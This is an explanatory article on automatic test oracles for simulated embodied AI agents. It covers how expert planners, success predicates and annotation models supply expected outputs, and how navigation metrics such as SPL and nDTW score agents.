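# Automatic ground truth for testing AI agents: simulator information, expert planners and annotation models

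## What is a test oracle, and what does a simulator know that the agent does not?

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a system behaved correctly on a given input. This procedure is easy to write for a calculator. For an AI agent that moves through a house and acts on what its camera shows, judging behavior is a large part of the work of testing, and it is often left to a person who watches the run. Researchers who test agents in simulation often don't need that person, because the simulator stores facts that the agent has to discover, such as where the walls and objects are and what each action did. Planning programs use those facts to work out what the agent should have done, and image-labelling models can do something similar with the agent's camera views.

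Suppose someone tells a household robot to take the towel from the bathroom and put it on the table in the bedroom. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, give a language model almost exactly this sentence as a pattern for writing test instructions. The robot looks into two rooms and stops beside a table. A tester must now judge whether the towel is on the table, whether the robot went straight to the bathroom or wandered through every other room first, and whether it mistook a bath mat for a towel along the way without affecting the result. Each judgment needs its own expected output, meaning a statement of what the robot, or one part of it, should have produced.

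### The oracle problem and the kinds of oracle

Software testers faced this difficulty long before there were household robots. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It reports that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades but had put much less effort into checking the outputs. A program can write ten thousand towel instructions overnight, but if only a person can tell whether the robot obeyed them, someone has to watch all ten thousand runs.

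Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record *a* of a test (what the tester did to the system and what the system did in response) and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it may give no verdict on some records. They also define the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right. Nobody has *G* except for trivial programs, but it can be used to define two properties of real oracles. An oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is correct. For example, a check that looks only for a towel on the table is unsound if the owner also cares about the vase that the robot broke on its way. An oracle is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything correct. A rule that accepts only the shortest route is incomplete, because it rejects a robot that took a good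 detour.

Robotics researchers use "ground truth" more loosely, to mean both the simulator's records and anything computed from them. "Pseudo ground truth" is a more careful term for reference answers that an algorithm or a model produces and testers treat as true.

The survey sorts oracles by where their information comes from:

- A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal statement of what the system should do. Assertions belong here: true-or-false expressions that a program evaluates as it runs.
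- A derived oracle draws on some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the system, its documentation, or a second program that does the same job.
- An implicit oracle relies on what is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash.
- A human oracle is a person who looks at the result and decides.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. The other 56 dealt with how to cope when no automatic oracle exists.

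Robot testing uses all of these. The natural choice for checking the end of the towel task is a success predicate, a true-or-false check on the simulator's state, such as "the towel is on the table". This is a specified oracle because it is an assertion. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form with a robot that must put a bowl in a drawer and close it. The check passes if the bowl is inside the drawer and the drawer is shut. Simulator functions provide the facts about contact and spatial relations, but each benchmark's developers write the rule by hand.

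A success predicate gives little information about how well the robot did the job. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) point out in *VISOR* that testers often go back to human viewers to judge this, but viewers are slow and do not always agree with one another.

An expert planner, a program that uses the simulator's map to compute a good route, is a derived oracle. So is an annotation model, a ready-made vision model that labels images in place of a human. Both resemble what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, an independently produced version of the program whose output the tester compares with the original's. The annotation model fits this description better because it receives the same image as the robot and produces its own list of what is in it. If the two lists differ, at least one is wrong, and it may be the annotation model's.

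The planner, by contrast, does not work from the robot's inputs. Pseudo-oracles arose as an answer to what Weyuker called non-testable programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. A robot searching an unfamiliar house for a towel resembles such a program, but in a simulator the tester already knows where the towel is. The planner can therefore look up the location and calculate the shortest path to it, while the robot has to solve a hard problem of vision and exploration. The planner's authority as an oracle comes mostly from this extra information, so it need not be any cleverer than the robot.

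### What the simulator stores and what the agent receives

The simulators Habitat, from Meta's AI laboratory, and AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, appear often in this research. They store similar kinds of facts, though the details differ.

The geometry of a simulated home is a mesh of small flat faces that form the walls, floors and furniture. Software can use the mesh to work out the walkable surface, the parts of the floor where the agent's body fits. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) models that body as a cylinder 1.5 m tall and 0.2 m across. The walkable surface serves as a global map, a complete record of where the agent can move. It is also enough to compute geodesic distance, the length of the shortest walkable path between two points, which can be twelve metres for a towel that hangs half a metre away on the other side of a wall.

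The *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (HM3D Semantics), published by Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues in 2022, stores object identities in an extra texture that covers the scanned surfaces of each building and gives every object its own colour. A text file links each colour to a name, such as "dishwasher", and to a room number. Researchers can therefore render any camera view twice, once as an ordinary image and once with each pixel's colour identifying the object it shows.

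The simulator also tracks the agent's exact position and heading, and it computes the effect of every action. In the AI2-THOR experiments in *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to pick up an object succeeds if it is within 6 cm of the gripper. The simulator records whether the attempt succeeded, even when the next camera image doesn't make that obvious.

The agent gets far less information than the simulator has. Krantz and colleagues give their agent a written instruction and one forward-facing camera, which records colour and depth at 256 by 256 pixels. The agent can move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop. It does not receive its location or heading. The agents that Chen and colleagues test see colour images to the front, left and right, and can take the same kinds of action. None of these agents can lift a towel, so a test that uses a towel instruction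 only checks whether the agent stops in the right place.

Privileged information is the set of facts that the simulator holds and the tested agent lacks. Ehsani and colleagues' planners, for example, use the 3D coordinates of every object, the walkable surface and the layout of the rooms to compute how to reach an object, grasp it, or visit every room in the house. They used the planners to produce training examples for an agent, not to grade it, but the same facts can be used for both. The finished agent has no access to this information when it runs, and works from the instruction, its own past actions and the images from two colour cameras.

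Which information is privileged depends on the benchmark, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which facts the agent had. Yadav and colleagues give their agents a GPS sensor and a compass, so the agent's own position is not privileged. In the original version of the instruction-following task that Krantz and colleagues adapted, the agent jumped between fixed points in a network, with about 117 points per building. It always had its precise location, and the network revealed part of the floor plan. When Krantz and colleagues removed these aids, a path that had taken four to six jumps took about 56 small actions on average, and their best agent reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in buildings it had not seen before.

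### Two navigation tasks, and two ways to go wrong

Krantz and colleagues adapted vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a task in which an agent uses camera images to follow a written instruction through a building. A typical instruction is to go down a hall, turn left at a wooden desk, continue to the kitchen and stop by the kettle. The instruction describes a route as well as a destination, so an agent can reach the kettle without following the instruction.

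In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav) the agent receives only the name of an object category, such as "chair", and must find an instance of it in an unfamiliar building. Any chair will do. The task sounds too simple to need much definition, but research groups had begun to interpret it in inconsistent ways, and a working group set out to settle the details. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommend counting an episode as a success only if four conditions hold:

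- The agent issues a stop action, which shows that it "believes" it has arrived.
- It stands somewhere that its body can actually stand.
- It is close to the object's surface, with 1 m as a reasonable starting value.
- The object is in view.

The Habitat challenge of 2020, a public competition on this task, had 21 goal categories, and "towel" was one of them.

The wording of the visibility condition can change whether an agent passes. Batra and colleagues allow a lenient version, in which the agent passes if it *could* see the object from where it stands by turning or tilting its camera. Yadav and colleagues use that version. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), an account of several years of such competitions, describes the rule as requiring the object to be in the camera's frame. A robot that stops half a metre from a chair, facing away from it, passes under the first rule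 and fails under the second. Both rules are checked automatically against exact simulator data, so the verdicts differ only because people defined success differently.

These criteria all concern task failure, meaning that the agent did not complete the task as the simulator defines it. For VLN, Chen and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent stops too far from the target or exceeds the step limit. They distinguish this from a capability error, in which one part of the agent deviates from its expected output. These parts are perception (what is in view), memory (what the agent has already seen), planning (the route it intends) and decision (the next action). A capability error does not always make the task fail. The robot that mistook a bath mat for a towel made a perception error, but if it then noticed the real towel and carried on, the task still succeeded. CanTest, the testing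 method that Chen and colleagues propose, is designed to connect capability errors to task failures.

A success predicate on the final state cannot detect errors that the agent recovered from. To find them, a tester needs the expected output at each step for the part of the agent being tested, so the oracle must supply much more than a single verdict at the end.

### What "without human labels" means

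Researchers call these tests automatic because no person labels each run. But people have usually done a lot of labelling beforehand, and the amount depends on where the scenes come from.

Scanned buildings need the most human labelling, because a scanner records shapes and colours but not which surface is a towel and which is a wall. Yadav and colleagues report that over 20 annotators spent more than 14,200 hours labelling 142,646 object instances in 216 scenes for HM3D Semantics. That is about seven years of full-time work for one person, or some 66 hours per scene and six minutes per object. The annotators spent around 640 of their hours on corrections, and Yadav and colleagues accept that some errors may remain. For the older *Matterport3D* (2017), crowd workers painted the first labels onto the scans, and ten expert annotators completed, fixed and verified them.

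Labelling a scene is laborious, but people do it only once, and each extra test then takes some computing time but no further labelling. Yadav and colleagues generated about 7.2 million ObjectNav training episodes from 145 of their labelled scenes, close to 50,000 per scene. They drew a goal category and a starting point at random and checked that a walkable path of suitable length connected them. They used the same procedure on other scenes to generate the evaluation episodes.

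Procedurally generated scenes are labelled as they are built. The program that builds the house puts the towel in the bathroom, so it has a record of the towel's name and position before anyone renders an image. Ehsani and colleagues used a generator called ProcTHOR to make about 200,000 houses of one to eight rooms. Most of the objects came from a library of about 40,000 3D models already labelled with an object type, a description and a size in metres. Labelling objects instead of scenes takes far less work, because one labelled towel can be reused in any number of bathrooms.

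Some synthetic scenes are built by people rather than generated. In the *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023), most layouts are realtors' re-creations of real houses, professional artists modelled the furniture, and four graduate students went through all the models to separate single objects from groups.

Human judgment also enters when developers write the success predicates and when people write the instructions. In the VLN data that Krantz and colleagues used, people wrote about three instructions for each path. Chen and colleagues instead have a language model compose instructions from the room and object labels of HM3D Semantics, so their tests still depend on 14,200 hours of annotators' work.

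The table sets out the three sources of expected output by what each one needs and what it can judge.

| Source of expected output | Kind of oracle | What it needs | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert planner on a global map | Derived (pseudo-oracle) | The walkable surface, the agent's position and the goal's position | The route, the next move and the distance still to go |
| Success predicate (state check) | Specified (assertion) | Object identities, positions and states, plus a rule written for the task | Whether the scene is in the required state |
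| Annotation model | Derived (pseudo-oracle) | The agent's camera images, with no privileged information | What the agent should have recognised and, over a series of images, remembered |

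## How does a full map become an expected route, and how is an agent scored against it?

An expert planner uses the walkable surface and the goal's position to calculate how far every point on the floor is from the goal, then chooses actions that shorten that distance. Calculating the distances is standard, but choosing the actions is harder because simulated agents move in fixed steps and turn through fixed angles, and the shortest path through a house rarely fits those steps and angles.

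### From a map to distances

Chen and colleagues give their navigation expert the global map and say that it uses "greedy pathfinding" to produce a "(near)optimal route". For the method they cite earlier work by Saurabh Gupta of Facebook AI Research and others. Gupta describes such a planner step by step in the notes to a program written for a Habitat navigation challenge. That program had to draw its own map from depth images as it went along, whereas an expert gets the map from the simulator. Once the map exists, the planning is the same:

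1. The program projects everything at the height of the robot's body onto a flat grid. The result is an occupancy map, which marks the cells that contain an obstacle.
2. It widens every obstacle by the robot's radius. The robot then counts as a single point, and any gap too narrow for its body has closed.
3. It spreads outward from the goal through the free cells and gives each one its geodesic distance.

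The AI Habitat simulator has ready-made tools for this. Its documentation page *habitat_sim.nav module* lists one class that builds a navigation mesh and finds paths on it, and another that "greedily fits actions" to the shortest path. A mesh serves the same purpose as the grid but divides the floor into polygons rather than equal squares.

The simplest method for the third step is Dijkstra's algorithm (1959). It gives the goal a distance of 0, then repeatedly takes the unfinished cell nearest the goal and checks whether its neighbours have a shorter route through that cell. If routes can only follow rows and columns, the distances are too long. For example, a point 3 m east and 4 m north of the goal gets a distance of 7 m instead of 5 m. Gupta uses the fast-marching method, which treats distance as the time a wave from the goal takes to arrive and largely removes this error.

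The goal has the lowest value on the geodesic map. The towel behind the wall, for example, is twelve metres away on foot. A robot that tried to reduce its straight-line distance to the towel would get stuck against the wall. On the geodesic map, the cell beside the wall has the value 12, and the values fall along the route to the door, through it and back to the towel. Every reachable cell except the goal has a neighbour with a lower value, so a program that always moves to a lower-valued neighbour cannot get trapped.

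One search covers every starting point, so the planner doesn't need a new one if the robot enters the wrong room. A tester can look up the expected move at any moment of a run, even long after the robot has left the planner's route.

### From distances to actions

The planner now applies the greedy rule of taking whichever action most reduces the distance to the goal. This gives the shortest route if each action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, every action counts equally towards the route's length, and the distances are measured in those same actions. A cell 20 actions from the goal then always has a neighbour 19 actions away, and no action can reduce the distance by more than one.

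Turning on the spot does not change an agent's geodesic distance to the goal. A planner that looks only one action ahead will therefore choose any forward step that gains even a centimetre over turning the robot to face the goal. Gupta's planner avoids this problem by simulating short sequences of actions, such as forward; left, forward; right, forward; and left, left, forward. It finds the sequence that lowers the distance most, performs the first action and then starts again.

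Replanning after each action can make an agent turn back and forth. After one left turn, a sequence that begins with a right turn may rank higher, and after that right turn, one that begins with a left turn may rank higher again. Gupta reports that the planner sometimes alternated between left and right turns endlessly. The fix was to detect this and carry out the whole chosen sequence before replanning. *One-4-All* (2023) describes similar behaviour in a physical robot that picks each action greedily and can only turn by 15 degrees. If the ideal turn is 7.5 degrees, both directions leave the robot equally far off, and it may swing back and forth between them.

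A more thorough solution is to include the robot's heading in the map. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on industrial navigation, does this to reward a robot during training. Its graph has a node for every combination of a position and one of 20 headings, 18 degrees apart. Each edge is one action, either a turn to the next heading or a forward move of about 1.5 m where nothing blocks the way. Each node's value is the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal. A robot that is 3 m from the goal and facing directly away from it needs 12 actions, ten turns and two moves. Each turn lowers the count by one, while the geodesic distance stays at 3 m. On this graph the greedy rule is optimal again. But the graph has 20 times as many nodes as one with positions alone, and it works only for a robot with those step lengths and turning angles.

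An oracle with a planned route can still miss the goal if it can't follow that route exactly. *BioVLN* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates biomedical laboratories in which a robot must stop on the side of an instrument where someone could operate it, such as the front of a centrifuge. The robot moves 0.25 m at a time and turns by 30 degrees. One method tested is an oracle that follows the shortest path computed in advance on the navigation mesh. Although it has all the relevant information, it reaches the goal in only 71.9% to 80.0% of runs, depending on the test set. Liu and colleagues explain that the goal points on the mesh "may be unreachable under discrete actions".

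Liu and colleagues call the oracle an empirical upper bound, but other methods exceed it. A robot that keeps heading for the nearest unexplored area succeeds in 74.4% to 87.5% of runs and does better than the oracle on all five test sets, though on the two sets with a reported significance test, the difference could be due to chance. A second oracle, which samples several points in front of the instrument and tries them until one works, succeeds in 83.3% to 92.5% of runs.

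I would not put all of the shortfall down to coarse steps, and the paper's own numbers give a reason.

The oracle's runs on the largest test set end 2.96 m from the goal on average. A successful run ends within 1.3 m, so the failed runs must have ended more than 7 m away on average, in laboratories that mostly consist of one room 8 m long. In those runs, the robot more likely got stuck on an obstacle early on, or the goal point was not connected to the rest of the floor, since overshooting by a step would not leave the robot 7 m away. Anyone who plans to use a planner's route as the expected output should first run the planner through the test to see whether it reaches the goal.

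*Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) includes this check when it converts routes from the older network of fixed viewpoints into actions that an agent can perform in Habitat. The program moves each viewpoint down from camera height to the floor, and a shortest-path follower then tries to come within 0.25 m of each point in order. The program either produces a complete list of actions or rejects the route.

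### Planners that do more than walk to a point

The planners that Ehsani and colleagues wrote for SPOC use information from the simulator to choose a route. For a task such as finding a mug, the planner looks up every valid mug in the house, selects the nearest by geodesic distance and follows the shortest path to it. The robot moves 20 cm at a time, so it can follow that path only approximately, and the planner computes a new path if the robot gets stuck. At the end, the planner turns the robot until the mug is roughly in the centre of the camera image.

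The planner picks up the mug in a fixed series of movements. It raises the arm to the mug's height, turns the gripper out of the way, extends the arm to the right depth, turns the gripper back, lowers it until it touches the mug, closes it and lifts. If the grasp fails, the planner can try again. It also randomly repeats grasps with 20% probability, so that an agent trained on the recordings can learn to correct small errors.

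The room-visiting planner computes the centre of each room from the layout. It then visits the rooms by depth-first search, following one chain of connected rooms to its end before backing up to the most recent untried door. At each centre it signals that it has finished a room, and after the last one it ends the task. Unlike the planner, a robot without the layout has no guarantee that it has seen every room.

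This route is good but not necessarily the shortest. If a robot is in a corridor with one room centre 2 m to the left and another 10 m to the right, visiting both takes 14 m going left first and 22 m going right first. Depth-first search guarantees that the robot visits both rooms, but it does not by itself favour the shorter order. Each leg follows a shortest path, but the order of the legs may be wasteful. A tester using this planner as an oracle could fairly check whether the agent visited every room, but should be more careful about counting a different order as a mistake.

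Ehsani and colleagues also use the planners to check that a task is possible. If any phase fails, they usually discard both the recording and the task. This avoids testing agents on impossible tasks, but it also removes possible tasks that are too awkward for the planner, such as those with an object that the arm can reach only from an unusual angle. The remaining tasks are therefore a little easier than the full range of tasks possible in those houses.

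### Success weighted by path length

Once the planner has supplied the shortest distance, the simplest use for it is as a yardstick for the agent's own path. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out the recommendations of a working group that wanted one main score for navigation. They chose success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/*N*) · Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

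*N* is the number of test episodes. For episode *i*, *Sᵢ* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *ℓᵢ* is the geodesic distance from start to goal, and *pᵢ* is the length of the path the agent took.

Suppose a robot attempts three episodes, each with a shortest path of 8 m. It succeeds in the first after travelling 10 m, which scores 8/10 = 0.8. It succeeds in the second after 16 m, which scores 8/16 = 0.5. It fails the third, which scores 0 whatever path it took. The SPL is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.43, while the success rate is 0.67.

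Agents that behave very differently can have the same SPL. Anderson and colleagues describe one that takes the shortest route half the time and fails otherwise, and another that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary, both with an SPL of 0.5. The success rate is also useful, because dividing SPL by it gives the average efficiency of the successful runs.

In 2018 the working group expected 0.5 to be a good SPL in reasonably complex buildings that were new to the agent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, using 100 instruction-following episodes with a single colour camera, no map and no training for navigation. At its highest reasoning setting, the model had a success rate of 81.3% and an SPL of 71.5%, so its successful runs averaged about 88% efficiency. The comparison with 2018 is loose because the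 working group recommended a success radius of twice the robot's width, or 0.4 m for their robot, while Dai and colleagues used the 3 m that is usual in VLN.

The success radius also affects the efficiency score, because the shortest path *ℓ* runs all the way to the goal but the agent may stop before it gets there. If the goal is 8 m away and the agent stops 3 m short, it needs to walk only 5 m, so it can walk an extra 3 m without lowering its score. In *BioVLN*, the exploring robot's SPL equals its success rate to three decimal places on every test set, as if no successful search had involved any detour. The success radius there is at most 1.3 m, which seems too small to explain this fully.

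SPL also ignores time. An agent could spin on the spot for a minute at every doorway and still score 1, because spinning adds nothing to the length of its path. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) point out that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that can steer while it drives may get round a corner faster in a wide curve than by stopping to pivot, but SPL scores the pivot higher because the path is shorter. Their metric replaces the two lengths in the formula with the agent's completion time and the fastest time possible for a robot with its speed and steering. On a physical robot, an agent that could drive in curves finished 35% faster than one with the same top speeds that had to stop to turn.

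Accounting for a robot's turning speed makes planning harder. A navigation mesh doesn't include that information, so Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a separate search that samples points on the floor and joins them with arcs. Ehsani and colleagues use a simpler method, weighting success by the length of the episode instead of the path, partly because a robot that is picking something up may not be travelling. SPL also penalizes an agent for having to search for its goal, since *ℓ* is calculated as if the agent knew where to go.

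### Scoring the whole route

Path length and time don't measure whether an agent followed an instruction. If an agent is told to pass the wooden desk on its way to the kettle but takes a slightly longer route that misses the desk, it still gets an SPL close to 1. *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule* (2020) describes this weakness.

The problem is worse in Room-for-Room, a dataset with more roundabout routes, some of which return to their starting point. The shortest path from start to goal can then have length 0, so an agent that walks the whole loop exactly as instructed gets 0 divided by the length of its walk, which is an SPL of 0.

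*General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score that compares the agent's entire path with a reference path. Dynamic time warping (DTW) has long been used in speech processing, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. For navigation, it pairs the points of the reference path *R* with the points of the agent's path *Q*. The first points of the two paths must be paired with each other, as must the last points, and the pairing can never move backwards along either path, but one point may be paired with several others. DTW is the smallest total distance between paired points that any such pairing allows.

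A program can find it by filling in a table. Let *C*(*i*, *j*) be the smallest total distance for the first *i* points of the reference and the first *j* points of the agent's path. Then *C*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between reference point *i* and agent point *j*, plus the smallest of *C*(*i*−1, *j*), *C*(*i*, *j*−1) and *C*(*i*−1, *j*−1). The answer is the entry that covers all the points of both paths.

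Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) turns this total into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW(*R*, *Q*) = exp(−DTW(*R*, *Q*) / (|*R*| · *d*))

|*R*| is the number of points in the reference, and *d* is the distance that counts as success, 3 m in the Matterport3D buildings. When the two paths have the same number of points and pair off one to one, DTW/|*R*| is the average gap between them. A gap of zero gives a score of 1, and an average gap of 3 m gives about 0.37. Ilharco and colleagues also define a stricter version, SDTW, which equals nDTW if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.

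Unlike some earlier scores, nDTW depends on the order in which an agent visits places. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a robot told to fetch the newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom first visits all the right places but cannot do the task. Coverage weighted by length score (CLS), an earlier measure of how closely an agent follows a path, gives both routes the same score.

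Nine raters ranked sets of five random paths against a reference to test whether nDTW agrees with people. nDTW matched the raters' ranking better than CLS did in 162 sets and worse in 46. SDTW beat SPL by 219 sets to 17. The raters were asked which path they would prefer if they had instructed a robot to take the reference path, so the results support nDTW when somebody wants a particular route. They provide little evidence about cases where the person only cares about the destination.

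The nDTW score also depends on how far apart the reference points are compared with the agent's steps. Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to the density of points, but this holds only if both paths become denser together. Suppose a straight 6 m corridor has four reference points, 2 m apart, and an agent walks down it perfectly in steps of 0.25 m. Most of its 25 positions fall between reference points, and their distances to the nearest one add up to 12 m. Dividing by 4 · 3 (the number of reference points times the 3 m threshold) gives 1, so the walk scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The reference points should be about as far apart as the agent's steps, which they will be if a follower has walked the route and recorded every action.

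### Two equally good routes

SPL and nDTW can give very different scores for the same run. Suppose an obstacle stands between the start at (0, 0) and the goal at (4, 0), in metres. The planner's reference route goes round one side, and the agent takes the mirror-image route round the other.

| Point | Reference | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) | 3 m |
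| 3 | (2, 1.5) | (2, −1.5) | 3 m |
| 4 | (3, 1.5) | (3, −1.5) | 3 m |
| 5 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 m |

Both routes are about 5.6 m long. If the obstacle fills the space between them, no shorter route exists, and the agent's SPL is 1. For nDTW, the best pairing matches each point with its mirror image, and the straight-line gaps through the obstacle add up to 9 m. With *d* = 3 m, the score is exp(−9/15), or about 0.55. If the tester measures the gaps by walking distance instead, as Ilharco and colleagues suggest for networks of fixed points, the score falls to about 0.43.

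The agent did nothing wrong here. The planner picked one of two equally short routes, perhaps because of the order in which its program examined the neighbouring cells. *VLNVerse* (2025), a navigation benchmark, describes a high nDTW as a close match to "the optimal path", but this example has two optimal paths and only one can be the reference.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research*, see this strictness as an advantage. They compare scores partly by whether each has a "unique optimum", meaning that only an exact copy of the reference gets full marks. They argue that an agent off the reference path may wander over undesirable ground, and that the score should reflect how faithfully it followed the instruction. That makes sense when the instruction specifies the route. They also list SPL as having a unique optimum, which is incorrect because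 the mirror-image route gets full marks too.

*EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) acknowledges that nDTW penalises a different route to the same place, and also reports the agent's final distance from the goal in its main comparisons. This distance shows whether the agent arrived or got lost, but not whether its route was a good alternative or a long detour. SPL can help distinguish these two cases. If an agent reached the goal with a low nDTW, a high SPL means it probably took another reasonable route, while a low SPL means it took a long detour.

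GPT-6-Astra's successful runs mostly stayed close to the reference, with a median nDTW of about 90%, but roughly 9% of them scored below 50%. In one of these, the model entered a bedroom, checked the rooms it had passed against the instruction, went back to the kitchen and found the correct bedroom from there. It stopped 0.7 m from the goal with an nDTW of 27.5% and an SPL of 41.2%. The low SPL confirms that the model took a detour rather than an equally direct alternative to the reference route.

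When only the destination matters, a tester can use the map of distances instead of a reference route. If an agent walks 1 m and its geodesic distance to the destination falls by 1 m, it has wasted no movement. The difference between the distance walked and the fall in geodesic distance at each step shows where the agent wasted movement. The sum of these differences shows how much it wasted, which is zero for both mirror-image routes around the obstacle.

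This doesn't work for an instruction to pass the obstacle on the left, because the distances don't depend on the instruction. An agent given that instruction should be scored against a reference route, and 0.55 may even be too high a score for one that passed on the right. The towel instruction from Chen and colleagues' tests is different, since it names two rooms and a table but no route between them. They measure planning error as 1 − nDTW, so an agent that planned the mirror-image route would have an error of 0.45 even though its plan was as short as the expert's.

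## How can a simulator check tasks that change objects, such as putting a bowl in a drawer?

When a robot has to put a bowl away, where the bowl ends up matters more to the tester than the robot's route. A success predicate can check the bowl's final location from the simulator's state.

### Checking the final state

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, present 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm and write each goal as a set of predicates that must all be true. Some predicates describe a single object, such as Open(X) or TurnOff(X). Others relate two objects, such as On(A, B) or In(A, B). The goal for putting a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closing it is:

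In(bowl, bottom drawer) ∧ Close(bottom drawer)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The simulator function for In tests whether the first object lies within the volume of the second and touches it.

A LIBERO run ends as soon as every predicate is true, so the robot doesn't have to signal that it has finished, which an ObjectNav agent must do. It also can't undo a success by reopening the drawer.

The verdict is a single true or false, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. A robot that never touches the bowl gets the same verdict as one that puts the bowl in the drawer but leaves the drawer slightly open.

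A robot can also pass by accident. Valle and colleagues describe runs in which a robot dropped an object just outside a cabinet and then closed the door, which pushed the object inside. For an earlier paper, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), Valle, Lu and colleagues had three experts grade 908 runs that had passed checks on the final state. Many were poor. Robots hit things or dropped objects repeatedly, and some seemed to have succeeded by chance.

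An agent that succeeds by luck still leaves the object in the right place, and a success rate over many runs includes lucky successes in proportion to how often they happen. But this kind of luck depends on the details of the scene, so the rate may not hold for a cabinet whose door swings the other way.

### Splitting an instruction into steps

Valle and colleagues' method, MANGO, uses language models to write a check for each step of a task. It is for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These robots have no separate planning program whose plan a tester could inspect.

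MANGO splits an instruction into atomic tasks, each a single operation such as opening or picking up. An atomic task has parameters, so the same check for Open(X) works for a fridge, a drawer or a microwave. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the atomic tasks and their checks are:

| Atomic task | What the check tests |
|---|---|
| Open(fridge) | The fridge door is open |
| Pick(bottle) | The robot is holding the bottle |
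| Place(bottle, fridge) | The bottle is inside the fridge |
| Close(fridge) | The fridge door is closed |

The order matters for some of these steps but not for others. Valle and colleagues write the whole check as:

(Open ∥ Pick) ≺ Place ≺ Close

The symbol ∥ means the robot may do the two steps in either order, or both at once if it has two arms. The symbol ≺ means everything on its left must be complete before the step on its right. The four checks can't all pass at the same moment, because the door can't be both open and closed. The program therefore has to check the simulator's state throughout the run and record each step as complete when its condition becomes true.

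Suppose one robot fails to open the fridge, and another opens it but drops the bottle on the way. Both fail a check of only the final state. MANGO's check shows that the first robot failed at Open, while the second completed Open and Pick but failed at Place.

A third robot drops the bottle on the edge of the fridge, and the closing door pushes it in. This robot passes the final-state check, but whether it passes the step-by-step check depends on when the bottle gets inside. If the bottle gets inside only as the door shuts, the run fails because Place was not complete before Close. If it crosses into the fridge a moment before the door is fully shut, the formula as written accepts the run. A stricter check for Place could require the door to be wide open when the bottle goes in.

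### How MANGO writes the checks

MANGO works in three stages:

1. It reads a set of example instructions and writes a library of atomic tasks, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one.
2. It writes a check for each atomic task from the functions that the simulator offers.
3. For each instruction, it selects the atomic tasks, puts them in order and fills in the names of the objects.

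Each stage uses AI models as a generator, one or more assessors and a judge. The generator writes a draft, and each assessor checks it for particular kinds of fault, such as an atomic task that combines two operations or an object that isn't in the scene. The judge reads the assessors' reports and either accepts the draft or sends it back with corrections. The first two stages allow up to 10 rounds of revision, and the third allows up to 25.

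In one example, an assessor objected to a pick-up check that tested only the object's height, since a robot could knock an object upwards without holding it. The finished check also requires the object to touch the gripper.

The third stage includes an ordinary program that tests whether the draft can run. Language models sometimes call simulator functions that don't exist, or give a function the wrong kind of object.

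The first two stages need few examples. Valle and colleagues found that, on average, three or four varied instructions produced a library of atomic tasks equivalent to those produced by the full sets of 10 and 24. A tester can then add instructions without rebuilding the libraries, as long as the new tasks use the same operations.

### How well the generated checks worked

Valle and colleagues tested MANGO on LIBERO_10, which contains ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, and on RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop, which has 24 household tasks for a humanoid robot. They ran each version of the method ten times on each benchmark. The table shows the share of generated checks that could run in the simulator and how similar the generated checks were to handwritten ones. Similarity is based on how many characters a person would have to change, and 1 means identical.

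| Version | Could run, LIBERO_10 | Could run, RoboCasa | Similarity, LIBERO_10 | Similarity, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MANGO | 79% | 93% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Open-source models in every role | 51% | 45% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One model per stage, no assessors or judge | 11% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Without the library of atomic tasks | 99% | 22% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Without the library of checks | 36% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
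| Without the program that tests whether a draft runs | 47% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

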